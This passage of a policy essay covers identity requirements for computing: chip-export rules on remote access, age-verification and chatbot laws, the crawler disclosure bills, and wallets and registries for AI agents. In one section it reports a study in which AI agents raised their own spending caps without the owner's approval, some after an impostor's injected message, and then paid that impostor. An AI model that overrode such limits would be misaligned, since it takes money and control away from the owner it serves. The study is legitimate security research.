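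CCIA and the Coalition also questioned whether the 1977 law gave Commerce the power to impose these requirements. CCIA argued that the law covers transactions with a foreign interest, while the draft would in practice have forced providers to check Americans dealing with Americans. It also argued that Congress had amended the law to stop presidents from regulating the flow of information across borders, which is much of what cloud companies sell. The first argument looks stronger because it is based on the practical flaw that nearly every opponent had noticed. No court considered either argument.

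### Why Commerce never finished the rule

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and doubted that complaints from industry or allied governments would stop it. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it since. The basic identity checks were based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued and which stayed in effect after the change of president.

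The 2024 election probably did more to stop the rule than any public comment. Biden left office with the draft unfinished, and on January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the AI reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. Commerce could still have required providers to verify their own foreign customers, but it would first have had to separate that requirement from the rest of the draft, as the Chamber had asked a year earlier.

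The objections may have mattered by making the draft harder to finish in time. Commerce had to resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, find a workable way to recognise Americans and define the AI models it wanted to know about. But companies and civil-liberties groups both raised the legal conflict, and CDT and GNI receive money from technology companies, so it is difficult to credit either side alone. As with FinCEN's wallet rule, an outgoing administration ran out of time, though no court had rejected the idea and Congress had not forbidden it.

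### Identity checks through export control

A year later Commerce again required identity checks, this time as a condition for selling chips. On January 15, 2026, it began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to have "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep military users and other barred parties from using the chips over the internet.

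The seller must also give Commerce a list of the people and companies expected to rent the chips remotely who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there. As written, the requirement has no minimum size, so the list would include a student in China who planned to rent one chip for an afternoon. The American government would learn the student's name without a subpoena or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

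In 2024 opponents had two good ways to oppose a demand like this, but neither works well against the January rule. One was the Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies that provide storage or processing to the public. Under the January rule, a chip seller passes on a list it got from a buyer abroad. The other was to send the agency large numbers of comments, as people did in 1999. Commerce issued the January rule in final form without asking for comments, because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public.

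Export law had a gap because it developed around shipping goods, and someone in Beijing who uses a chip in Tokyo over the internet has not received a shipment. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology as it controls exports. The margin suggests that such measures meet little resistance when legislators see them as aimed at China. By contrast, in 2024 the House split almost evenly over a bill to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers.

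Commerce took a partial step on its own in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The licence covers the chip, but whether one is needed depends on who will use the chip remotely. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. Retailers and social-media companies can still use the chips for systems that recommend products or posts.

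The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 chip has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must add up the computing power of all its "linked" sites, those that share work as a single system.

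If a data centre in Norway rents 500 H200s to a Chinese software company and 300 to a German carmaker, the Chinese company's chips come to about 7.9 million TPP, well under the limit. If the carmaker turns out to have a Chinese parent, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. The operator therefore has to investigate who owns its corporate customers, including some that rent far fewer than 760 chips. Commerce's text requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership.

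Private individuals have much less to fear from this rule than from the 2024 draft. It concerns the nationality of companies, and people in the United States don't have to send a passport to a web host. Its high threshold also leaves out the small clusters a runaway AI might rent, which is a problem for researchers who favour KYC checks on compute. But the rule establishes that a company may have to find out who is using its computers as a condition of having the best chips. Lowering the threshold or adding countries would be a much smaller step than creating the system was.

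The rulemaking process also gave opponents little chance to stop the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. It took effect on November 19, 2026, four days after Commerce released the text. Commerce is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so civil-liberties groups can still ask for changes.

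Companies may have a better chance of changing the requirement. Complaints from industry and allied governments helped persuade Commerce to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The law firm Morrison Foerster is advising clients to comment on the threshold and on how operators should count linked sites. It also calls some of Commerce's statements about the legality of past rentals to Chinese firms "contestable". A higher threshold would satisfy many data-centre operators without changing the principle that they must identify their customers.

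### State "right to compute" laws

While the federal government was tightening control over who may use powerful chips, some state legislators tried to protect the use of computers from government restriction. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator known for privacy bills, sponsored it, and the Frontier Institute, a local free-market think tank, campaigned for it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative legislators, has since adopted a version for other states.

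The Montana law treats owning and using computing resources for lawful purposes as part of the rights to property and free expression. The state government must show that any restriction on that use is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and those laws usually fail. The Montana law still allows for some safety rules, since it requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a plan for managing the risks.

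If Montana itself required identification to rent a server, opponents could sue under this law. They would first have to persuade a judge that an identity check restricts the use of a computer and is more than a formality. If they did, their case would be stronger than a challenge to a similar federal rule under *Miller* or *Shultz*. But a judge would probably accept that stopping a rogue AI outbreak was a compelling interest, and the two sides would then argue about whether checking every customer was necessary.

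The Montana statute restricts only state and local authorities, and under the Constitution valid federal law overrides state law. Montana could refuse to let its officials help enforce a federal identification rule, since the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not commandeer them. But refusing would make little practical difference, because Commerce's cloud proposal would have applied directly to providers, including those with servers in Montana.

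## Age checks and laws that make bots identify themselves, 2025 to 2026

While Montana was limiting what its government could demand of computer users, other states began requiring websites and apps to check people's ages, and New York's legislature voted to make web-reading software identify itself. Age checks are especially hard for civil-liberties groups to oppose because supporters can point to particular children who were harmed. Opposition to the bot laws rests on a newer claim, that people may use software to read public web pages without saying who they are.

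### What the Supreme Court decided in *Paxton*

The Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors have to prove they are adults, for instance with a government ID, and whoever runs the check may not keep the identifying information. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the law, and its lawyers included the ACLU. The coalition argued that many adults would give up lawful material rather than link their names to it.

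The outcome depended on how strictly judges should examine the law. In 2004 the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on the same problem, so the government had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. It lost, largely because parents could install filtering software. In June 2025, six justices applied intermediate scrutiny to the Texas law instead. Under that test a state needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method, so the availability of filtering software mattered much less.

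Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that Texas may keep such material from minors, and that this power includes asking everyone for proof of age, as shops do for alcohol. He held that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid the check and that the burden on them is incidental. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought Texas might have passed even that test. She was more troubled than Thomas by the loss of privacy, because visitors give a website information about themselves and their viewing habits without knowing where it will go.

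Thomas's reasoning could weaken later claims to anonymity. If a government may deny something to one group, it may apparently ask everyone to show they aren't in that group. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on cloud services was similar, since in practice Americans would have had to prove they weren't foreigners.

The analogy has limits. Thomas relied on minors having no right to the material, but most people who rent a server or publish a leaflet have a right to do so. *McIntyre* and *Bonta* also remain good law. And Texas barred whoever checked ages from keeping identifying information, whereas a customer identification program exists largely to keep that information for investigators.

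### Checks in app stores and operating systems

Some lawmakers have tried to move the check from individual websites to the phone. Utah passed the first app-store law in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later. The Texas law required companies such as Apple and Google to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, get a parent's consent whenever a minor downloads or buys an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age category. Supporters argue that one check at the store is easier for parents than dozens of separate ones and shares less personal data. Meta backs the approach, which puts much of the work on Apple and Google.

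EFF opposes mandatory age checks because they make adults give up privacy to use lawful services. That objection is stronger for app stores than for pornography sites. Most people can avoid a pornography site, but they can't do much with a phone if they can't install apps. Under the Texas law, they would have had to prove their age even to download a weather app.

CCIA, the trade association that had opposed the cloud rule, challenged the Texas law. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman, who had earlier upheld the Tornado Cash sanctions, blocked it days before it was to take effect. He applied strict scrutiny because most apps carry speech that minors are entitled to see, and he compared the law to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. His ruling was preliminary and Texas appealed, but it suggests that *Paxton* may not help a state much in defending age checks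 that cover mostly harmless material.

California chose a milder design in October 2025. From January 2027, companies that make operating systems must ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age bracket to apps that request it. The law as passed lets the account holder enter an age or birth date without showing a document. This meets much of the privacy objection because it creates no new store of passports and driver's licences, but a child with her own device can lie. If many do, legislators will be under pressure to demand proof, and the system for passing the answer to apps will already be in place.

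### Chatbots and the GUARD Act

In September 2025, parents told a Senate subcommittee that their teenage children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The next month Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would bar minors from "AI companions". Supporters say companies have failed to protect children on their own, and that asking users to tick a box confirming they are 18 does not keep minors out.

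EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) accepts that the reported cases are serious but objects to the bill's definitions. An "AI chatbot" would be any system whose answers the developer hadn't fully written in advance, which could include a search engine that uses AI. A "companion" would be a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate interpersonal or emotional interaction. EFF points out that a homework helper might tell a student "good question" and a shop's customer-service bot might apologize for a late parcel. A company facing steep penalties might decide that both bots count as companions and block teenagers from using them.

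The ban itself covers only companion chatbots, so EFF is predicting that cautious companies would also block minors from everyday tools, though it sometimes writes as if the bill did this directly. Its objection on behalf of adults is stronger. Ticking a box would not be enough to prove age under the bill, so an adult who wanted to ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a divorce might first have to upload an ID or go through an outside age-checking firm. EFF would prefer better safeguards and enforcement against companies that do harm.

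EFF expected a key vote on the bill in late April 2026, but the bill does not appear to have become law. In late October, Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. States have moved faster. On October 28, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, such as encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human. The state attorney general can sue for damages or have a chatbot shut down.

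New York's law also requires age checks, but with safeguards. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several methods, at least one of which doesn't rely on government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. The first safeguard helps people without government ID, and the second reduces the risk of leaks. Every adult user still has to pass a check, though, and the alternatives to ID have drawbacks. Software that estimates age from a face, for example, needs a picture of the face. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

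One of the laws California passed in September is closer to what EFF asked for. Levy reports that it requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. A developer could meet many of these requirements by making the chatbot safer for everyone. But the governor also signed a ban on addictive social-media features for users under 16, and a platform that wants to keep those features for adults will need some way to tell who is under 16.

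### What the crawler bills require

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now use them to collect text for training models and to fetch current pages when someone asks a question. Each request normally includes a "user-agent string", a short line of text naming the software, which websites use to decide what to send back and whom to block. But a crawler can send a false string and easily pass for an ordinary browser.

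On June 5, 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill against such disguises, the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026). It covers any software that accesses a news source, expressly including AI agents. In July, two Republicans and a Democrat in the House introduced a broader federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026).

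| | New York bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website, platform or online service |
| What a bot must disclose | The software, its version, the company behind it and everything the content could be used for | Its identity, its purpose and the proposed uses of the content |
| What is illegal | Undisclosed crawling that burdens a news source or causes it economic harm | Undisclosed crawling likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation, and disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI |
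| Largest penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| Publisher's power to unmask | Subpoena before any lawsuit | None |

The New York bill's subpoena provision is the part that most resembles an identity requirement for people. Suppose a freelance reporter suspects that a newspaper chain is quietly publishing articles written by AI. She writes a crawler that looks like an ordinary browser and collects a few thousand of the chain's stories. The chain notices the traffic and asks a court clerk for a subpoena. The bill says the clerk "shall" issue it, without requiring the chain to show any damage. Her internet provider then has to give the chain enough information to identify her.

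She may not have broken the law, because the bill bans undisclosed crawling only if it burdens the site or causes economic harm. But the bill doesn't define economic harm, and the chain might say that it lost subscribers because of her article. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) note in *Web Scraping Digest*, a law firm's analysis, that the bill appears to place no limit on how a publisher uses what it learns, so once the chain has her name, it could also send her a threatening letter or bring a different claim.

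An ordinary reader who asks an AI agent to compare how five newspapers covered a strike could face a similar problem, because the agent counts as a crawler and has to disclose everything the articles could be used for. The bill doesn't make clear whether the reader or the company that runs the agent is responsible.

### Why publishers want disclosure

News companies complain about the cost of serving so many bots and about lost business. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) says that bots now account for more than half of web traffic worldwide, and that many ignore industry standards or pose as people. Michael Gianaris, the Democrat who sponsored the New York bill, wrote that stealth crawlers let technology companies "free ride" on journalists' work while drawing readers away from publishers' sites, according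 to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026).

Disclosure would show publishers which AI companies are copying their articles, so they could demand a licence fee, block the crawler or sue for copyright infringement. James Silverberg, who runs the licensing organisation ASCRL, calls transparency the foundation of any effective licensing market. Bria, an AI developer, also supports the federal bill and says it is asking for the rule to apply to itself. Companies that already pay for content have a reason to want their competitors to pay too.

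The campaign has money and political access. In late September, executives from more than 300 publishers, including the heads of Condé Nast and USA Today Co., went to Washington to lobby for the federal bill (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). The bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the time, and legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah had proposed similar rules. The federal bill leaves state laws in force, although the publishers' trade group describes it as a single national standard.

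### EFF's case for anonymous crawling

EFF agrees that some crawlers do real damage by requesting pages so fast that a site slows down or fails. But it argues that the publishers have misidentified the problem, because the damage comes from the rate of requests, whether or not the crawler gives its name. An anonymous crawler that visits once a minute, for example, does no damage. EFF therefore wants technical limits on aggressive crawling, such as a cap on the number of requests, and no duty to identify the person behind the crawler.

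It also argues that some useful work depends on disguise. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon ranked its own products above competitors with better ratings. Its crawlers identified themselves as Firefox browsers so that Amazon would show them what a shopper would see. ProPublica built a tool that imitated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered people towards more expensive products. If either had announced itself, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it different results. Security researchers monitor the web in similar ways, and EFF's Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks trackers, relies on anonymous crawling to find them.

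According to EFF, Facebook retaliated against researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation on its platform by closing their accounts and telling them to withdraw what they had published. The argument is the same as in *NAACP v. Alabama*, that forced disclosure exposes people to retaliation, but with a company in place of the state government. Software has no right to free speech, so any constitutional claim must belong to the person who runs the crawler or to the public that reads the results.

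EFF's two main examples fit the federal bill better than the New York one. Both investigations were about Amazon, which isn't a news source, so New York's bill would not have applied to them. The federal bill covers every website and bans undisclosed bots likely to burden a site's "commercial operation". Amazon could argue that a damaging investigation imposes such a burden. A reporter who disguised a crawler as a person and then used an AI model to sort the results might also break the bill's second rule, because she would be using the disguise "in connection with" generative AI.

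EFF also overstates what New York's bill prohibits. It says the bill would make it illegal to crawl news sites without disclosure, but doesn't mention that the bill also requires a burden or economic harm. A letter to Hochul from 18 civil-society organisations, which EFF joined, refers to "criminalizing" automated access, although the penalties are civil. The letter is right about the more important point, that publishers could unmask people without showing any misconduct.

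The reply about aggressive crawling doesn't resolve the publishers' economic complaint. A limit on requests would protect a server, but a crawler that stays within the limit can still copy every article over a few weeks and help an AI company keep readers away. EFF calls the economic fears legitimate but offers publishers little in return. A large operator can also get around request limits by spreading its requests over thousands of IP addresses, so that each looks like a single reader. Publishers have a fair point that they need some other way to recognise such traffic.

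Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' trade group, says existing tools can't stop malicious foreign actors who disguise their identity. A disclosure law would probably not stop them either. They are unlikely to send accurate user-agent strings because a state or federal law requires it, and an American agency would have trouble fining them. Cloud companies had made much the same point about skilled hackers and KYC checks.

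### Other opponents of the New York bill

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages, joined the request for a veto even though the bill is meant to relieve the strain that AI crawlers put on servers, including its own. It noted that the bill would do nothing for Wikipedia or libraries, which face the same traffic but are not news sites. It also feared that publishers would use compulsory identification to block archivists along with everyone else.

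NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies, opposed the bill for different reasons. In its letter to the legislature, NetChoice (2026) said the definition of a crawler would cover search engines, price-comparison tools and the software that generates link previews. It argued that companies could owe $15,000 a day for visiting a site they didn't know was covered, and that nobody could list every possible use of a page in advance. Its main objection to the subpoena was that it would invite abusive lawsuits.

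Much of this opposition would disappear if New York dropped the list of uses and punished only companies that knowingly broke the law. NetChoice described the user-agent string as an existing standard and objected to the duties that go beyond it. An amended bill could therefore satisfy many of NetChoice's members while still requiring a reporter's crawler to identify itself, but EFF and the Archive would have little reason to accept it.

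### Hochul's decision

The bill was still waiting for Hochul's signature on October 13, according to Martinez and colleagues, and it is unclear whether she has acted on it since. New York governors have until the end of the year to sign or veto bills, and often take longest over controversial ones, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) explains. They can also sign a bill in return for a promise that lawmakers will amend it. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that Hochul made at least five such deals in a batch of 61 bills she finished in late November, and vetoed 21 of the 61.

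One of those vetoes gives the crawler bill's opponents some hope. Hochul rejected a bill requiring AI systems to warn users that the systems' answers may be inaccurate, saying that it applied to all of them regardless of context and might raise constitutional problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, but trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. The crawler bill has a similarly broad definition and some of the same kinds of opponents.

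Less than four weeks earlier, she had signed the chatbot law, which also restricts AI companies and makes adults prove their age. That law was about children harming themselves, while the other bill was about wrong answers. An election also fell between the two decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive. The case for the crawler bill doesn't involve harm to children, but New York's broadcasters and newspaper publishers lobbied for it, and a governor has reasons to stay on good terms with them. She seems at least as likely to sign it with amendments as to veto it, and the subpoena would be the easiest part to narrow.

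### Web Bot Auth

Websites may get reliable identification of bots even if every one of these bills fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. Its basic method uses the same kind of signature that lets people spend cryptocurrency:

1. The bot's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a web address.
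2. When the bot requests a page, it signs the request with the private key and says where to find the public one.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that the request came from whoever controls that key, and decides whether to send the page.

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but forging the signature requires the private key. This also protects honest operators, since an impostor can no longer pretend to be a known bot such as Google's crawler. The signature doesn't by itself reveal a legal name. How much it reveals about the person depends on what the operator has to publish or prove before a site will trust the key.

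EFF supports the group's efforts to protect sites from overload. It opposes the cryptographic identification because once major crawlers sign their requests, a site can block everything that isn't on an approved list. The site could then charge for a place on the list, or leave off competitors, critics and archivists. Anonymous crawlers would fail the check automatically, so no site would have to ban them explicitly.

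EFF also opposes work by a second IETF group, AI Preferences. That group is developing a way for publishers to object to AI uses of their pages through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Crawlers have traditionally obeyed the file voluntarily, but EFF warns that the new signals could become legally binding in some countries. EFF says it and its allies have so far resisted some of the most dangerous IETF proposals.

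Civil-liberties groups have a harder time fighting standards than laws. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a researcher generally has no constitutional claim if a private website turns them away for lacking a signature. EFF can argue inside the IETF, which is open to anyone, but large companies can pay engineers to attend every meeting and can adopt a design before the group finishes it. Such companies are also developing credentials for AI agents that spend money. Shops have a more obvious reason to identify these agents, since they need to know who will pay.

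## Wallets for AI agents and proposals to register their owners

An agent wallet is a payment account or cryptocurrency wallet from which an AI agent can spend. Some agents pay with ordinary payment cards, so a bank already knows who is behind them. Others pay in stablecoins and may need only a cryptographic key. Academics and governments have begun to propose ways to attach a name to the agent itself, though few of these proposals would require anyone to register yet.

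### An $80 train ticket, paid by card

Suppose a woman adds her card to an AI agent's service and asks the agent to buy her an $80 train ticket. In a typical scheme, the card network gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits she sets. The agent finds a train, signs its request so that the railway's website can tell it from an unknown bot, and pays with the token. The network passes the charge to her bank, which approves or refuses it.

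Card companies are turning to Web Bot Auth for the signature. EFF fears this method will shut out anonymous crawlers. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, announced that it was working with Visa and other payment companies to build a system based on Web Bot Auth.

The woman's bank verified her identity when she opened her account, and the railway may want a passenger's name as well. If the agent did something illegal, investigators could trace the token to the bank and subpoena her details. A government that wanted to know who made card payments would therefore need few new rules, though gift cards bought with cash are the main gap.

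### A two-cent question, paid in stablecoins

Before it buys the ticket, the agent might query a private database to find out which trains usually run late. The query costs two cents, less than the fee on most card payments. x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in 2025, makes such small sales practical. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that nobody built.

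1. The agent requests the answer from the database.
2. The database replies with code 402, its price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with its private key and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The database company, or a payment firm working for it, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain.
5. The database sends the answer.

Nobody in this exchange asks for a name, and the agent never opens an account with the seller. Someone may still have given a name to set up or fund the agent's wallet.

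A company that provides a wallet may know who owns the agent. But an agent can also run free wallet software and hold its own key, with no provider involved. A person who bought coins with dollars has usually identified herself to an exchange, but an agent that earned its coins by selling something to another agent may never have used an exchange.

The company that issues a stablecoin usually controls the smart contract that records who holds the coins, so it can freeze the coins at any address without knowing whose they are. Nobody has this power over bitcoin. The GENIUS Act, which takes effect by January 2027, requires American issuers to run customer identification programs. These mainly cover people who buy coins from the issuer or cash them in, and do not cover most people who hold the coins in between. A government could order issuers to block every transfer between addresses whose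 owners had not identified themselves. Unlike FinCEN's 2020 proposal, such an order would reach self-hosted wallets directly.

The seller is the remaining party that could ask who is paying. A database company that has received a two-cent payment has little reason to find out who sent it, unless the law requires it to or it wants to exclude some customers.

Any such rule would affect few people for now. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reported in March that Circle and Stripe were racing to build payment systems for a market that did not exist yet. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the operator of an agent with a wallet can still switch off the model or the computer it runs on, though this assumes the operator is still in control.

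### Cloudflare's wallets and handles

Cloudflare announced a wallet and an identity tool for agents on August 4, 2026. According to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, the customer keeps her money in an Account Wallet and creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent. She can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum for any one payment. An agent with $10 could try hundreds of services at a few cents each without asking her, and could not lose more than that $10.

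The identity tool, cloudflare.pay, gives customers a readable handle that they can extend to their agents. A seller that sees "research.example.cloudflare.pay" can tell which customer the agent works for. Cloudflare lets agents choose whether to show the handle, so it is easier to avoid than the headline *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) suggests. The handle also reveals less than a KYC check would. It shows who authorised a request but lets the user remain pseudonymous (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloudflare launches wallets for AI agents & payments*).

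In this case, the wallet provider knows the account and the seller may see a handle. An exchange may also know the customer, depending on how she adds money. Cloudflare planned to let customers in some countries add money from ordinary accounts, and to let "eligible users" send stablecoins they already held. None of this was working in August. Search Engine Journal noted that customers could reserve a handle at launch, but that Cloudflare described the payment features in the future tense.

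Showing the handle may not stay optional in practice, because sellers may decide to serve only agents they can identify. Papper compares an unidentified agent to someone using a virtual private network, who may be trustworthy but has to prove more. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that when an agent turns up, "you need to know who sent it", according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026). His company also sells websites tools to block bots and charge them, so it would profit if identification became normal.

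### Agents that raised their own spending limits

A spending limit protects the owner only if the agent can't change it. In October 2026, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale reported in *I-HITL* that many agents could. They tested a wallet from Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC and promises that agents will operate within limits the user has set.

The researchers put $10 in the wallet and capped spending at one cent a day. Any attempt to raise the cap triggered a request for the owner's confirmation. They gave the agent the kind of access that people often give a personal assistant and told it to act only on the user's instructions. The tasks never mentioned the cap. The researchers ran each of three experiments twenty times with each of ten AI models.

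In one experiment, the agent had to pay three invoices of one cent each, which the cap did not allow. Nine of the ten models raised their own cap in at least one run, even though nobody was attacking the system. When an outsider sent a message encouraging the agent to raise the cap, the number fell to seven because some models recognised the trick. In another experiment, the user asked only for a summary of her messages, while an outsider posed as her and demanded two cents. Five models raised the cap and paid the outsider.

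The general weakness was that the owner's confirmation relied on something the agent could also access. Circle has since added a warning about this arrangement to its documentation.

A model that broke the limit once in twenty attempts counts the same under "at least one run" as one that broke it every time. The rates varied widely between models, and the more capable models were not reliably better or worse. The researchers tested only one company's wallet, though they say others use similar designs. The agents in the invoice experiment were trying to finish the job, and some owners might not have minded that they broke the limit. But an owner sets a limit for cases where she and the agent disagree about what the job requires.

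Breckenridge and colleagues also proved that no procedure can guarantee that a human approved a payment if everything the owner sends to the wallet company passes through a machine the agent controls. The owner needs a separate device that can prove it created its own signing key. Ordinary authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet these conditions. The researchers built a phone app that does, in which the owner approves each action with a button or a fingerprint. The app relies on Apple or Google to vouch for the phone, and it can't stop an owner from approving everything without reading it.

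The study raises a problem for efforts to identify the owners of agents, because a name attached to a wallet shows investigators whom to question but not whether that person approved the payment. A woman whose agent paid a sanctioned hacker could truthfully say that she had limited it to one cent a day. An owner who had carelessly let the agent approve its own requests could say the same. The stronger version of the researchers' system also addresses that case by preventing owners from handing over the power to approve requests.

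Ari Juels, who worked on the study, and Marino had argued a year earlier, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), that this access creates new ways for AI to do harm. Some banks have begun to block agents or let them only read account information because they cannot tell authorised agents from rogue ones. Such businesses have a reason to want an agent ID, a credential that identifies the agent and who is responsible for it.

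### Who would learn the owner's name

Alan Chan and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go much further, proposing that agents eventually be required to operate through registered companies. Estonia's government wants people to be able to register a code for their agent. Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, has called for a common system for identifying agents on government networks.

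| Proposal | Whom or what it identifies | Who sees the identity | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One running copy of an AI system | Anyone who deals with it | No, but businesses could insist |
| Arbel and colleagues | The human owners of a company that AI agents run | The registry and investigators; other parties normally see only the company's credential | Not at first, but eventually |
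| Estonia's agent code | A person and the agent acting for them | Authorities, through a shared register | No |
| Cossa's identity system | Agents on government systems | Government agencies | Only inside government, if at all |

Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI agents IDs that could identify even a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies a single aircraft. Someone dealing with an agent could use its ID to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought IDs would be most useful for agents that move money or contact people. They expected demand to drive adoption, for instance because some businesses would prefer agents with IDs.

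Arbel and colleagues doubt that demand for credentials would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. A money launderer would rather not know who the other party is, and an honest shop may prefer to avoid the expense of checking. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take significant actions in public to have a registered "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Businesses would have to verify the A-corp's credentials before dealing with it, and a business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

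Arbel and colleagues compare their proposal to know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks. Each A-corp would have a unique number and a cryptographic key, and its owner could give subordinate agents limited authority, such as permission to spend up to $100. A national registry would let a seller check that authority in a fraction of a second. Owners would have a reason to register before the law required it, because they would normally risk only the money they had put into the company. They also expect that an AI system that copied itself without a registered company would have trouble buying compute, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue.

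The plan protects privacy better than its resemblance to bank rules suggests. Sellers normally wouldn't see the owner's name, just as they don't see a cardholder's bank details, but investigators could obtain it when needed. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would cover only riskier fields such as finance and health care.

But the exemption for people acting for themselves would shrink as they delegated more errands. Someone who can buy a book in person with cash might have to own a registered company to send an agent for it. The agent would also present the same company's credentials at every purchase, so shops that pooled their records could build a profile of the company's purchases, and a single leak or subpoena could attach the owner's name to all of them. EFF made a similar complaint about blockchain addresses in 2021. The ownership records would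 also need careful protection, because Arbel and colleagues describe the registry as public while promising to keep owners' names from the people those owners deal with.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan is the closest to becoming law. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within set limits, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An owner might let the agent read data but not send anything, or make payments only up to a fixed sum. Without such limits, people may have to let an assistant do everything they can do online.

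In *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of the public debate, Ilves (2026) says that Estonia's plan only extends the country's existing system for letting one person act for another. Economy minister Liina Vahtras also said that agents would not get identities of their own. Some headlines suggested instead that Estonia was giving legal rights to machines.

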